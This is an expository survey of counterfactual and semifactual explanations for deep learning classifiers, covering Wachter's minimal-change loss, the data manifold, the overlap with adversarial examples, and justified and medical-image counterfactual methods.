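# Plausible counterfactual and semifactual explanations for deep learning classifiers

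## Counterfactuals, semifactuals and the data manifold

Counterfactual and semifactual explanations account for a single decision of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, by showing what it does with a changed version of the input. The changed version is a counterfactual if the classifier puts it in a different class from the original, and a semifactual if the class stays the same. Both come from explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of opaque models understandable to people, and both work on a trained classifier without retraining or simplifying it.

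In *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, Kenny and Keane (2020) took an image labelled "8" that a neural network had classified as a "3". The network was trained on MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. A factual explanation would show a real training image that the network also classifies as "3" and represents similarly. The counterfactual that Kenny and Keane generated redraws the digit with a cursive stroke that makes it a recognisable "8", which the network classifies as "8". A semifactual would add only part of that stroke, showing that the network would still have answered "3" even if the writer had closed the loop that far.

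All three kinds of explanation work for correct classifications as well as incorrect ones. For example, Kenny and Keane's semifactual starts with a "9" that the network classified correctly. They opened its loop until it looked rather like a "4", but the network still classified it as a "9".

The same forms exist for tabular data, where each input is a row of named values. A bank's system might explain a refused loan factually (an earlier customer with your profile asked for this amount and was refused), counterfactually (if you had asked for slightly less, you would have got the loan) or semifactually (even if you had asked for slightly less, you would have been refused). Each value in a table has a meaning that a customer can understand, but a single pixel of an image means nothing by itself, which causes much of the difficulty with images.

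### The classifier and its decision boundary

An MNIST image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, which the classifier receives as a list of 784 brightness values, or a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The query $x$ is the input whose classification someone wants explained, and the classifier $f$ assigns it the class $c$, so $f(x) = c$. A counterfactual is a changed version of the query, $x'$, for which $f(x')$ is a different class $c'$, called the counterfactual class. A semifactual is a changed version for which $f(x')$ is still $c$. When the network has misclassified the query, as with the "8", the obvious counterfactual class is the true label. When it was right, a person or a procedure has to choose one of the nine other digits.

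Kenny and Keane divide a neural network that classifies images of digits into two parts. The first, larger part turns the image into latent features, the numbers that the network computes internally to represent an input. Here the latent features are the values in the last layer before the output. The second part turns them into ten class probabilities, one per digit, which add up to one. The network predicts the digit with the highest probability. A class probability of 0.95 does not mean that the network is right 95 times in a hundred, and Kenny and Keane acknowledge that researchers do not regard these probabilities as a reliable measure of certainty.

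The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. Between "3" and "8", it consists of the images for which the classifier gives those two digits equal probability and every other digit a lower one. A counterfactual lies across the boundary from the query, and a semifactual lies on the same side. In *"Even if" Explanations*, a survey of semifactual methods, Aryal and Keane (2023) show this in a diagram with a query, two semifactuals on its side of the boundary and a counterfactual on the other. They rate the semifactual that is further from the query and close to the boundary as the better one, because a trivial change that leaves the class the same is uninformative.

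A counterfactual describes what the classifier's output depends on, not what makes a digit an "8". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) make this point explicitly in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, the paper that brought counterfactuals into the debate over automated decisions. They compare a classifier with a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. That person would not have trusted somebody with a different star sign, whether or not star signs have anything to do with honesty. Similarly, a counterfactual can be correct but silly if the classifier depends on something silly.

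### The data manifold

Images of digits occupy a tiny part of the space of 28 by 28 greyscale grids. With 256 shades of grey, there are about $10^{1888}$ possible grids, and nearly all of them look like static. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) make the same observation about photographs in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, noting that drawing pixel values at random would practically never produce a natural image.

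A "3" tilted by a degree or drawn with a slightly thicker stroke is still a "3", so each digit has neighbours that are also digits. The manifold hypothesis holds that data of this kind lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, illustrate this with points on a cylinder. Each point has three coordinates in the surrounding space, but two are enough to locate it on the cylinder, so the cylinder's intrinsic dimension is two.

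MNIST images lie in a 784-dimensional space. Nobody knows the intrinsic dimension of the data in advance, but *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites estimates between 7 and 13. If those are about right, an image of a digit can change in roughly a dozen independent directions and still show a digit, while more than 770 other directions lead away from the digits.

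This thin region of real data is called the data manifold, and an input outside it is off-manifold. Static is off-manifold, and so is a neat "8" covered with a faint speckle that no pen or scanner would produce, even if a reader never notices it. Calling the region a single manifold is a slight simplification. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) estimated the intrinsic dimension of each class separately and found that it varied widely between classes in all but one of the datasets tested, which fits a collection of separate surfaces better than a single one. This matters for counterfactuals because they have to get from one class to another, and an image halfway between a "3" and an "8" may belong to neither class.

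Nobody has an exact description of the manifold. Researchers have only a sample from an unknown distribution, in this case 70,000 images. They fit a model to the sample and use it to judge new images. Any claim that an image is on-manifold therefore depends on a model of the data, which may be wrong.

The same reservation applies to plausibility, which in its technical sense means how close a generated example is to the real data. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, call a counterfactual plausible if it could be a draw from $p(x \mid c')$, the true distribution of inputs in the counterfactual class. *CounterFlow* (2026) requires the density of that distribution at the counterfactual to exceed a fixed threshold. Under either definition, a flawless "3" is an implausible counterfactual if the counterfactual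 class is "8". Both definitions also refer to an unknown distribution, so applying them requires a proxy for it.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) starts from the human sense of "plausible" and then interprets it technically as lying within the data manifold. This interpretation is common in the field, but it assumes that images within the manifold are the ones people find plausible, and only experiments with people can test that.

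### Models that stand in for the manifold

The stand-ins are mostly generative models. Such a model is trained on a large collection of examples, and the result is a network that approximates the distribution behind them (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025, opening chapter). Researchers can then draw new examples from the network. In work on counterfactuals, a model that produces realistic examples this way is called a generator. Five types of network recur, and Chen (2026) derives the mathematics of each in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*. Readers can follow the methods if they know each network's inputs and outputs.

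An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and then reconstructs the image from that code. It tends to reconstruct images like those it was trained on with little error and to distort unfamiliar ones.

A variational autoencoder takes an image and outputs a probability distribution over codes, along with a reconstruction of the image. Once trained, it can also generate a new image from a random code.

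A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. During training, a second network classifies images as real or generated, and the first network learns to produce images that the second classifies as real.

A normalizing flow converts an image into an equally long list of numbers through reversible steps, and also computes a value for how probable the image is. Running the steps in reverse converts random numbers into an image.

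A diffusion model takes a noisy image and outputs a slightly cleaner one. Applied many times, it turns pure noise into a new image, or a query image with some noise added into a realistic image that resembles the query.

### Three views of a good counterfactual

For almost any query there are a great many counterfactuals, because every input on the far side of the boundary is a candidate. Kenny and Keane produced a second one for their misread "8" by making a minimal edit, the smallest change to the query that flips the classifier's decision. To a human eye nothing has happened to the digit, yet the network now answers "8". An adversarial example is just this sort of thing: an input changed so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier changes its answer. (Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, wants to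 reserve the name for cases where the new answer is wrong, which would let the edited "8" off.)

Altmeyer and colleagues compared three published counterfactual methods on a simple network that scored above 90 per cent on MNIST. They used each method to turn a correctly classified "9" into a "7". The method of Wachter and colleagues, which looks for a nearby input, returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original. A method that relies on the network's own confidence returned something that looked like an adversarial example. The third method, which searches among the codes of a variational autoencoder, returned an image that looked much more like a "7". The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a "7", so that probability cannot be used to decide which is best.

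Researchers have given three answers to what should settle it.

One criterion for a good counterfactual is closeness to the query. For Wachter and colleagues, an ideal counterfactual changes the query's values as little as possible, so their method searches for the nearest input that produces the desired output. They took this from the philosophical idea of the closest possible world, in which something is different but everything else stays as close as possible to the actual world.

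Another answer is realism, the view that a counterfactual should look like real data from the counterfactual class, even if that takes a larger change. Kenny and Keane take this view. They call plausibility the major challenge for such explanations and want people to be able to see and understand the changes.

The third answer is faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what the classifier has learned. Altmeyer and colleagues define it by replacing the true distribution $p(x \mid c')$ with $p_\theta(x \mid c')$, the distribution of inputs for that class implicit in the classifier with parameters $\theta$. If a network has learned an odd version of a "7", a faithful counterfactual should look odd too. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern about classifiers that rely on a spurious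 cue, a feature that occurs with a class in the training data but has nothing to do with what the class means, such as the background of a photograph. They would prefer a counterfactual that exposes the cue to a better-looking one that hides it.

Realism and faithfulness coincide when the classifier has learned the data correctly, because the two distributions are then the same. They differ where it has learned the data incorrectly, and those are often the cases people want explained.

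The usual argument for semifactuals, which describe changes that make no difference to the outcome, is that they rule something out. In another loan example, from *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), an applicant who asked for $70,000 learns that even a request for $10,000 would have failed. The size of the loan is then probably not the main obstacle, but the applicant still has to find out what is, whereas a counterfactual would have given a change that works.

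Researchers agree less on how to define a good semifactual than on how to define a counterfactual. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that no formal definition is universally accepted and that the aims behind the existing ones conflict. The change should be as large as possible, so that the unchanged answer is informative, but it should also involve as few features as possible, so that people can follow it. Aryal and Keane add that the result should lie within the data manifold and that people should find it convincing. Psychologists have found that "even if" statements can persuade people that an outcome was inevitable. It is an open question to what extent such persuasion comes with a better understanding of the classifier.

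## The view that the smallest change explains best

The case for the closest counterfactual begins with a theory of what counterfactual sentences mean. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed ordering possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) by their similarity to the actual world. On this theory, "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true if the match lights in the most similar worlds in which the speaker strikes it. The room still has oxygen in those worlds, because removing it would change the facts more than the sentence requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker and others developed the same idea around the same time, and philosophers still disagree about whether similarity gives the right logic.

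Lewis asks what would have followed from a change in the facts. Wachter and colleagues reverse this question, starting with a different decision and looking for the smallest change in the facts that would have produced it. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to somebody who earns £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. An income of £1 million would also have been enough, but knowing this tells the applicant very little about the bank's threshold. If £45,000 is the lowest sufficient income, the applicant also knows that £44,000 would have failed, which a more distant counterfactual cannot show.

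Some psychological research also supports this view. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) cite experiments in which people found an imagined event more plausible the more it resembled what had happened. In their own experiment, users learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from ones drawn from the training data.

### The legal argument

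Wachter and colleagues also had a legal reason for preferring short, simple counterfactuals. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mentions an explanation of automated decisions only in a non-binding recital, so in their view nobody had an enforceable right to one. They instead asked why people would want an explanation, and identified three purposes: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to get a different one next time.

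They argued that a counterfactual helps with all three, and that companies have few grounds for refusing to provide one, since it reveals neither the algorithm nor other customers' data. The GDPR, for example, lets people correct wrong data about themselves, but a company need not tell them which records mattered, so someone contesting a decision might have to check tens of thousands of entries. If a counterfactual mentions only income, they can go straight to the income record.

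In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, went further than Wachter and colleagues on the right to an explanation and endorsed something close to their remedy. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, but it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The judges did not require the change in data to be as small as possible, and the case concerned a credit record, whose entries a customer can read.

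### The loss and the search

Let $g(x)$ be the number behind the network's decision, such as a risk score or the probability of the counterfactual class, and let $y'$ be the value it should have had. Wachter and colleagues look for the input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\bigl(g(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The squared difference, or prediction term, is zero when the network gives exactly the desired output and grows as the output moves away from it. The distance term, $d(x, x')$, measures how far the counterfactual is from the query. Minimising the distance alone would return the query unchanged, while minimising the prediction term alone could return any input that gives the desired output, however far it is from the query.

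The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily error in the output counts relative to distance from the query. When it is low, the search tends to stay near the query even if the output is wrong. Raising it penalizes error more heavily, and in the limit the search selects the nearest input that reaches the target. In practice, Wachter and colleagues raise $\lambda$ in steps and stop when the output is close enough to $y'$.

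Training a network means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit a fixed set of data. The search for a counterfactual uses the same machinery, but the weights stay fixed and the input moves:

1. Start with random values for $x'$ and a low $\lambda$.
2. Run $x'$ through the network and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall with each input value.
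4. Shift every input value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and return to step 2 until the loss stops falling.
5. If $g(x')$ is still too far from $y'$, raise $\lambda$ and carry on.
6. Repeat the whole search from other random starting values and keep the best result.

The search is restarted because it can get stuck in a local minimum, a point from which every small step gives a worse result although a better solution exists elsewhere. The restarts can also turn up several different counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues think these will often help a person more than the single closest one, which may require a change the person cannot make.

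The phrase "without opening the black box" in their title applies only to the person who receives the explanation, because whoever runs this search needs the network's gradients.

### A linear example

Suppose a classifier with two features computes a score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ with weights $w = (2, 1)$ and answers "yes" if the score is positive. The query has a score of $-2$, so the answer is "no". The decision boundary is the line where the score is zero. Changing the query by $\delta$ adds $w \cdot \delta$ to the score, so a change that reaches the boundary must satisfy $w \cdot \delta = -s(x)$, which here is $2\delta_1 + \delta_2 = 2$.

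Infinitely many changes do that. To find the shortest in ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, one can use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|\,\|\delta\|$, in which the two sides are equal only if $\delta$ points along $w$. No change shorter than $|s| / \|w\|$ can therefore reach the boundary, and the shortest one has the form $\delta = t\,w$ for some number $t$. Putting this into $w \cdot \delta = -s$ gives $t\,\|w\|^2 = -s$, and so

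$$\delta = -\,\frac{s\,w}{\|w\|^2}.$$

Here $\|w\|^2 = 2^2 + 1^2 = 5$, so the smallest change is $\tfrac{2}{5}(2, 1) = (0.8,\ 0.4)$, which has length about 0.89. An even slightly longer step in the same direction flips the answer.

In the same example, a larger $\lambda$ brings the score closer to its target. With squared Euclidean distance and a target score of 0, the loss is smallest at $\delta = \frac{2\lambda}{1 + 5\lambda}\,w$. This change raises the score from $-2$ to only $-1.33$ at $\lambda = 0.1$, to $-0.33$ at $\lambda = 1$, and to $-0.04$ at $\lambda = 10$. As $\lambda$ grows, the change approaches $(0.8, 0.4)$ but never reaches it.

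### Why few features change

Wachter and colleagues recommend a different distance. The $L_1$ or Manhattan distance adds up the absolute changes in the features, and they weight each one:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, the median distance of its values from their median. Dividing by it makes a change of a given size count for less in a feature that varies widely across the data than in one that hardly varies.

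Without the weighting, the change $(0.8, 0.4)$ in the linear example has an $L_1$ distance of 1.2. Changing only the second feature, by $(0, 2)$, gives a distance of 2. Changing only the first, by $(1, 0)$, gives a distance of 1, the smallest that reaches the boundary. Each unit of change adds the same amount to the $L_1$ distance however much a feature has already moved, so the smallest change puts everything into the feature that shifts the score most. Under squared distance, each further unit in the same feature adds more than the last, so the smallest change is spread across the features.

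When the weighting is restored, the best feature to change is the one with the largest $|w_k| \times \mathrm{MAD}_k$. If the deviations were 1 and 3, moving the second feature by 2 would give a weighted distance of only two thirds, and $(0, 2)$ would be the smallest change. Neural networks are not linear, so changing one feature may not be enough, but the distance still favors changing few features.

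Wachter and colleagues tested this on tabular data about American law students. They trained a small network to predict first-year grades from a student's earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then looked for the changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to its two permitted values, one student's grade average had to fall from 3.7 to an impossible $-1.6$. Scaling each feature by its spread removed such impossible values, but all five students still needed a different grade average. With the weighted $L_1$ distance, no grade average changed, and three of the students needed only a different exam score.

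The other two students, both black, needed a different exam score and also had to be white. Nobody could act on that advice, but it shows that the network's prediction for these two students depended on race, which an auditor would want to know. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

Counterfactuals found using this distance may still change many features. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, point to tests in which many changed more than four. They also note that nobody had specifically tested the assumption that people do better with fewer changes in explanations of AI systems. They base the assumption on concept-learning experiments, in which people learning unfamiliar categories preferred items that differed in one feature at a time.

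### Nearest unlike neighbours

An older alternative uses an existing example instead of generating one. In case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by reusing stored cases, the nearest unlike neighbour is the training example most similar to the query among those in a different class. Keane and Smyth illustrate it with an app that predicts whether somebody is over the drink-driving limit. An 80-kilogram man has had six units of alcohol in an hour on an empty stomach, and the app predicts that he is over the limit. A stored case with the same details, except that the drinking took an hour and a half, is under the limit. From this real case, he learns that he should have drunk more slowly. A stored case of a woman who had eaten a full meal and drunk 6.5 units over three hours is also under the limit, but it explains much less because it differs in four ways at once.

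Good counterfactuals are rare among stored cases. Keane and Smyth define a good counterfactual as one that differs from the query in at most two features. They compared all pairs of cases from different classes in 20 standard tabular datasets, and in nearly all of the datasets fewer than 1 per cent of the pairs met this definition. When they treated values within 1 or 2 per cent of each other as equal, in a further test on five datasets, only about 11 per cent of cases had a good counterfactual anywhere in the data. They suggest that this shortage may be why most researchers turned to synthetic examples, since a search can construct a candidate for any query.

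Keane and Smyth's solution builds partly synthetic counterfactuals, in which each value comes from a real case but the combination may not. The method finds the existing good pair whose first member is most like the query, then copies the one or two differing values from the second member into the query. If the model still gives the old class, the method tries the values of other nearby cases in the counterfactual class until the answer changes. Copying from the best pair raised coverage from 11 to just over 40 per cent, and trying further neighbours raised it to just under 94 per cent.

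Looking up a neighbour is even less promising for images. Two handwritten digits normally differ in far more than two pixels, and a training set hardly ever contains a copy of the query with one stroke altered.

### A recent method for medical images

Most current methods for images use a generator, which some researchers object to. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue that this explains one black box with another. If the generated image shows a tumour, it is hard to tell whether the classifier responds to that sort of tumour or the generator tends to produce tumours that look like that. Their method uses only the classifier and its training images, and is for scans that the classifier has labelled healthy.

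In a preparation step that happens once, a program named ReX takes every training image that the classifier labels diseased, blanks out parts of it in many combinations, and records which combinations leave the label unchanged. It uses these results to rank the pixels by how much they contribute to the label, then extracts a small set of them. In the version that worked best, the classifier still labels the image diseased when everything outside this set is blank, and removing the set from the full image changes the label.

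Given a healthy-looking query image, the method finds the most similar diseased image and lists the brightness values in that image's stored set of pixels. It places a small rectangle on the query, centred where those pixels lay, though a clinician could choose another spot. Then it moves each pixel inside the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list and runs the classifier again. If the classification has not changed, it takes larger steps, up to a fixed distance limit, and if those fail, it tries a larger rectangle. Once the classification changes, it smooths the edges. The result is only approximately minimal, because the search considers one region and one list of values.

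Kelly and colleagues compared their method with a GAN and a diffusion model on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. They counted a result as a success only if the predicted class changed and the new image stayed within a given distance of the original. With distance measured by LPIPS, which is designed to agree with human judgements of similarity, their method succeeded on 85 per cent of the brain scans at a limit of 0.25 and on 67 per cent of the skin images at 0.48. It succeeded more often than both generators at small distances. On the skin images, the generators did better when the limit was looser, often by altering the picture substantially.

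That measure of success favours a method built for closeness, so a separate comparison is more informative. The GAN's counterfactuals resembled one another much more than the original images did, which suggests that it had learned one narrow transformation and applied it to every image. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that a shortcut in the classifier may have made this worse, but a clinician looking at the GAN's images could not have told the two causes apart. Their own method is limited to evidence that occurs in the stored images, and they have not yet tested whether clinicians find the results useful.

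They want the auditor to see when a small change with no medical meaning is enough for the classifier to label a scan "tumour". They do not claim that the altered scans look like real disease. This is the most consistent form of the closest-counterfactual view, since it treats an odd result as information about where the decision boundary lies.

### Changes that nobody can see

An auditor can only use a visible change, and the smallest change to an image may be invisible. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image a weight of 0.1, and a query has a score of $-2$. The smallest Euclidean change, by the formula above, brightens every pixel by about 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 7 of the 256 shades of grey. Under the $L_1$ distance, a smallest change could instead turn 20 scattered black pixels white, which would be visible but would not form a stroke.

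Wachter and colleagues recognised the problem themselves, observing that researchers who construct adversarial examples solve essentially the same minimisation problem as those who search for counterfactuals. They wrote that coming from a possible world matters at least as much for a counterfactual as being close to the query. They did not think counterfactuals could reliably explain decisions about images until researchers had found better ways to characterise what real images are like.

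## Why the smallest change can leave the data distribution

A classifier can learn nothing about a feature that never varies in its training data, but it still has to give that feature some weight. Suppose inputs have two features, and the second is 0 in all real data, like a corner pixel that is black in every image of a digit. A linear classifier has ended up with the score

$$s(x) = x_1 + 3x_2 - 1$$

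and answers "yes" if the score is positive. The query is $(0, 0)$, which has a score of $-1$, so the answer is "no".

All real data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$, which is the data manifold in this example. Along that line, the nearest point on the decision boundary is $(1, 0)$, at a distance of 1. If both features may change, the minimal-change formula gives $(0.1, 0.3)$, at a distance of 0.32. In both cases, a slightly longer step changes the prediction. The shorter step leaves the line of real data at an angle of about 72 degrees and ends at an input unlike any in the training set.

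The weight of 3 causes this, and training never tested it. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss $L$ with respect to that weight, which for a linear score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = L'(s)\, x_k .$$

Since $x_2$ is 0 in every training example, the slope for the second weight is always 0, and the weight keeps its random starting value. A starting value of $-3$ would have put the closest counterfactual at $(0.1, -0.3)$, and a starting value of 0 would have put it at $(1, 0)$. Each real input gets the same score from all three classifiers, so no accuracy test on real data can distinguish them, even though their closest counterfactuals differ.

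Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that something similar happens in a simple neural network. Their network has $m$ hidden neurons and $d$ inputs, and the training data lie in a linear subspace that leaves $\ell$ dimensions unused. Training leaves the neurons' weights along the unused dimensions at their starting values. If $k$ neurons are active on an input, then with high probability the output has a slope of at least $\sqrt{k\ell / 2md}$ in some unused direction. This bound can be applied roughly to MNIST, where Melamed and colleagues found that 153 directions account for 95 per cent of the variance in the images, leaving 631 almost unused. With half of the neurons active, the slope would be at least 0.45.

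They also proved that a small step in the unused directions flips the answer, and that the same step works for many inputs. However, the proof assumes that training changes only the first layer, and it requires far more unused dimensions than neurons, so 631 unused dimensions would be enough for only a handful of neurons. They suggest either starting with smaller weights or adding a penalty during training that pulls every weight towards 0. Both would help in the two-feature example. If the untested weight were 0.3 instead of 3, the closest counterfactual would be about $(0.92, 0.28)$, almost as far from the query as $(1, 0)$.

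Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured the effect in deeper networks. They generated images of letters from 1,000 fonts by a known procedure, so they knew the exact manifold. For each adversarial example, they looked for the nearest point on the manifold with the same letter and font. This was almost always the original image, so the adversarial changes had moved the images almost straight off the manifold. They found much the same on EMNIST, a larger dataset related to MNIST, where they could only approximate the manifold from neighbouring images.

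### Many small changes add up

Images have hundreds or thousands of features, which makes the problem worse. Take again the linear classifier with a weight of 0.1 on each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, but make some of the weights negative. Now move every pixel by 0.02, about five shades of grey, in whichever direction raises the score. (This ignores pixels that are already fully black or white.) Each pixel adds only 0.002, but together they add

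$$784 \times 0.1 \times 0.02 \approx 1.57,$$

enough to flip any query with a score above $-1.57$. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically shift by only about 0.06. This is why a classifier can cope well with random noise and still fail when the same amount of noise follows its weights.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If the largest change to any one pixel is fixed, the shift in the score can grow in proportion to the number of pixels. Networks with more inputs usually start with smaller weights, which slows this growth. If the weights shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, as in the network that Melamed and colleagues studied, the shift can still grow in proportion to that square root.

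The distance to the boundary is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that small adversarial changes are therefore possible when the score is small relative to that length. Here the vector has length $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$, so a query with a score of $-1$ is only 0.36 from the boundary. Turning a single black pixel white moves the image a distance of 1, and drawing a visible stroke takes dozens of such pixels, so a search for the smallest Euclidean change will return the faint speckle instead.

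Neural networks are not linear, and the argument does not fully explain their behaviour. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks it tested were not linear even between an image and its adversarial version, and were less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones. Freiesleben reviews several rival explanations, including the one in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), that the decision boundary is tilted and passes close to the real data just outside the manifold. The two-feature classifier fits this description because its boundary crosses the data line in the right place but at a slant.

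Freiesleben also reviews another explanation, that adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the class in real data but that people do not use. If this explanation is right, some of the speckle in a minimally edited image reflects what the classifier learned in training rather than weights that training left untouched.

### Are they the same thing as adversarial examples?

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, turn the overlap that Wachter and colleagues had noticed into a single formula for both searches:

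$$\arg\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = c' \neq f(x).$$

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares specific algorithms, including DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear around the current input, takes the shortest step to the boundary and repeats this until the class changes. For a linear score and squared Euclidean distance, increasing the weight on the prediction term in Wachter and colleagues' method brings its step closer to DeepFool's. In the two-feature example, both arrive at $(0.1, 0.3)$.

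Searching only among realistic inputs does not separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial attacks either. Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared a counterfactual method with an attack, both of which search a generator's latent codes. The two methods solve the same problem if they use the same generator and all features may change.

This raises the question of why the result seems to explain a loan decision but not the classification of an image. Wachter and colleagues suggested that attackers use unsuitable distances and that adversarial images do not come from a possible world. Browne and Swift reject both answers. Restricting the change to very few features does not help, because other researchers have fooled networks by changing a single, clearly visible pixel. They also doubt that adversarial images are impossible, since some still fool a network after being printed and photographed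 with a cheap camera.

Their own answer is that single pixels, unlike the entries in a table, mean nothing to people. They imagine an explanation based on the network's internal features instead, for example that the image would have been labelled "car" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. But neurons that respond to only one kind of thing are hard to find, and one that researchers examined responded to cats, foxes and cars.

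Meaningful features alone do not solve the problem, because $(0.1, 0.3)$ would be unlike any real case even if the two features in the example had clear names. The argument about printed images shows that adversarial images can exist in the world, which matters for security, but not that they resemble the data the classifier was trained to handle.

Freiesleben objects that an attack can also change meaningful features. In his example, an applicant gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she does, which the bank is unlikely to check. He also cites methods that produce understandable counterfactuals for images without using the network's internal concepts.

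By his definition, an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. He gives the example of an imaginary classifier that is always right. It has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals, such as a genuine "9" that resembles the "3" in the query. He adds a lesser difference, which is that a counterfactual must be the closest input with a different class, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose.

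The perfect classifier shows that the concepts differ, but it helps less in judging a particular counterfactual, because misclassification requires a true label. If the true rule in the two-feature example is "yes when $x_1$ is above 1", an input just beyond $(0.1, 0.3)$ is misclassified and therefore adversarial. If inputs with a non-zero second feature cannot occur and have no true label, the same input is not adversarial under Freiesleben's definition, yet it is no better as an explanation. Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels are often expensive or unknown and that nobody has a satisfactory formal test that works without them.

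*Counterfactual Training* (2026) replaces his definition with the older criterion that an adversarial change is too small to notice. The network generates counterfactuals during training and also uses those within a size limit as adversarial examples, so that it learns to resist such changes. By this criterion, an invisible minimal edit is adversarial whatever the true label of the edited input. This criterion is more practical for explanation, since people cannot learn much from a change they cannot see.

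Freiesleben also explains why the closest counterfactual for an image is so often misclassified. Real images of different classes are far apart, and the classifier has to assign every point in the empty space between them to one of a few classes. It is therefore likely to be unreliable on the nearest input that it assigns to a different class. He doubts that a better measure of distance would solve this. Adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so even a measure that matched human perception perfectly would rate them as close.

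### Justified counterfactuals

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, proposed a test based on the training data. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region where no such example supports the classifier's prediction.

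Their procedure starts with the nearest correctly classified training example from another class and uses its distance from the query as the radius of a ball around the query. It samples many points in the ball and runs the classifier on them. Points of the counterfactual class count as connected if a chain of short hops through other points of that class links them. The procedure then widens the search one training example at a time to see whether the remaining groups connect to a real example further out. Any group that stops growing without reaching one is unjustified.

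Laugel and colleagues applied this to small tabular datasets, including house prices in Boston and reoffending by defendants in the United States. Most of the classifiers were random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees. The researchers then ran three counterfactual methods on the queries for which more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

| Dataset and classifier | Queries with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Justified results on the most exposed queries |
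|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 63–70% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 67–83% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 84–100% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 93–100% |
| Reoffending, random forest | 81% | 94–98% |

The ranges in the last column cover the three methods. Unjustified counterfactuals existed near many queries, but the methods returned them much less often, even in the worst neighbourhoods. The method that tries to change the fewest features did best or tied for best on every dataset. Growing Spheres, which looks for the nearest counterfactual in Euclidean distance, never beat either of the others. Laugel and colleagues suggest that searching further from the query helps a method avoid the pockets.

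A justified counterfactual can still be off-manifold. A linear classifier has no isolated pockets, because the straight line between any two inputs on the same side of its boundary stays on that side. An input just beyond $(0.1, 0.3)$ is therefore justified, because it is connected to a real "yes" such as $(2, 0)$. The test detects fragments of a class that are cut off from the data, but it can't detect weights that the data didn't constrain. Laugel and colleagues left high-dimensional data to later work, but reported that adversarial examples seemed to pass as justified in their early experiments. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a counterfactual image is realistic.

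### Errors on the manifold

A classifier can also misclassify images that stay on the data manifold. Stutz and colleagues constructed such adversarial examples by training a generator for each class, converting an image into its latent code, and searching for a small change to the code that made the classifier give the wrong answer. Each generator had learned only one class, so the image generated from the changed code should still belong to that class.

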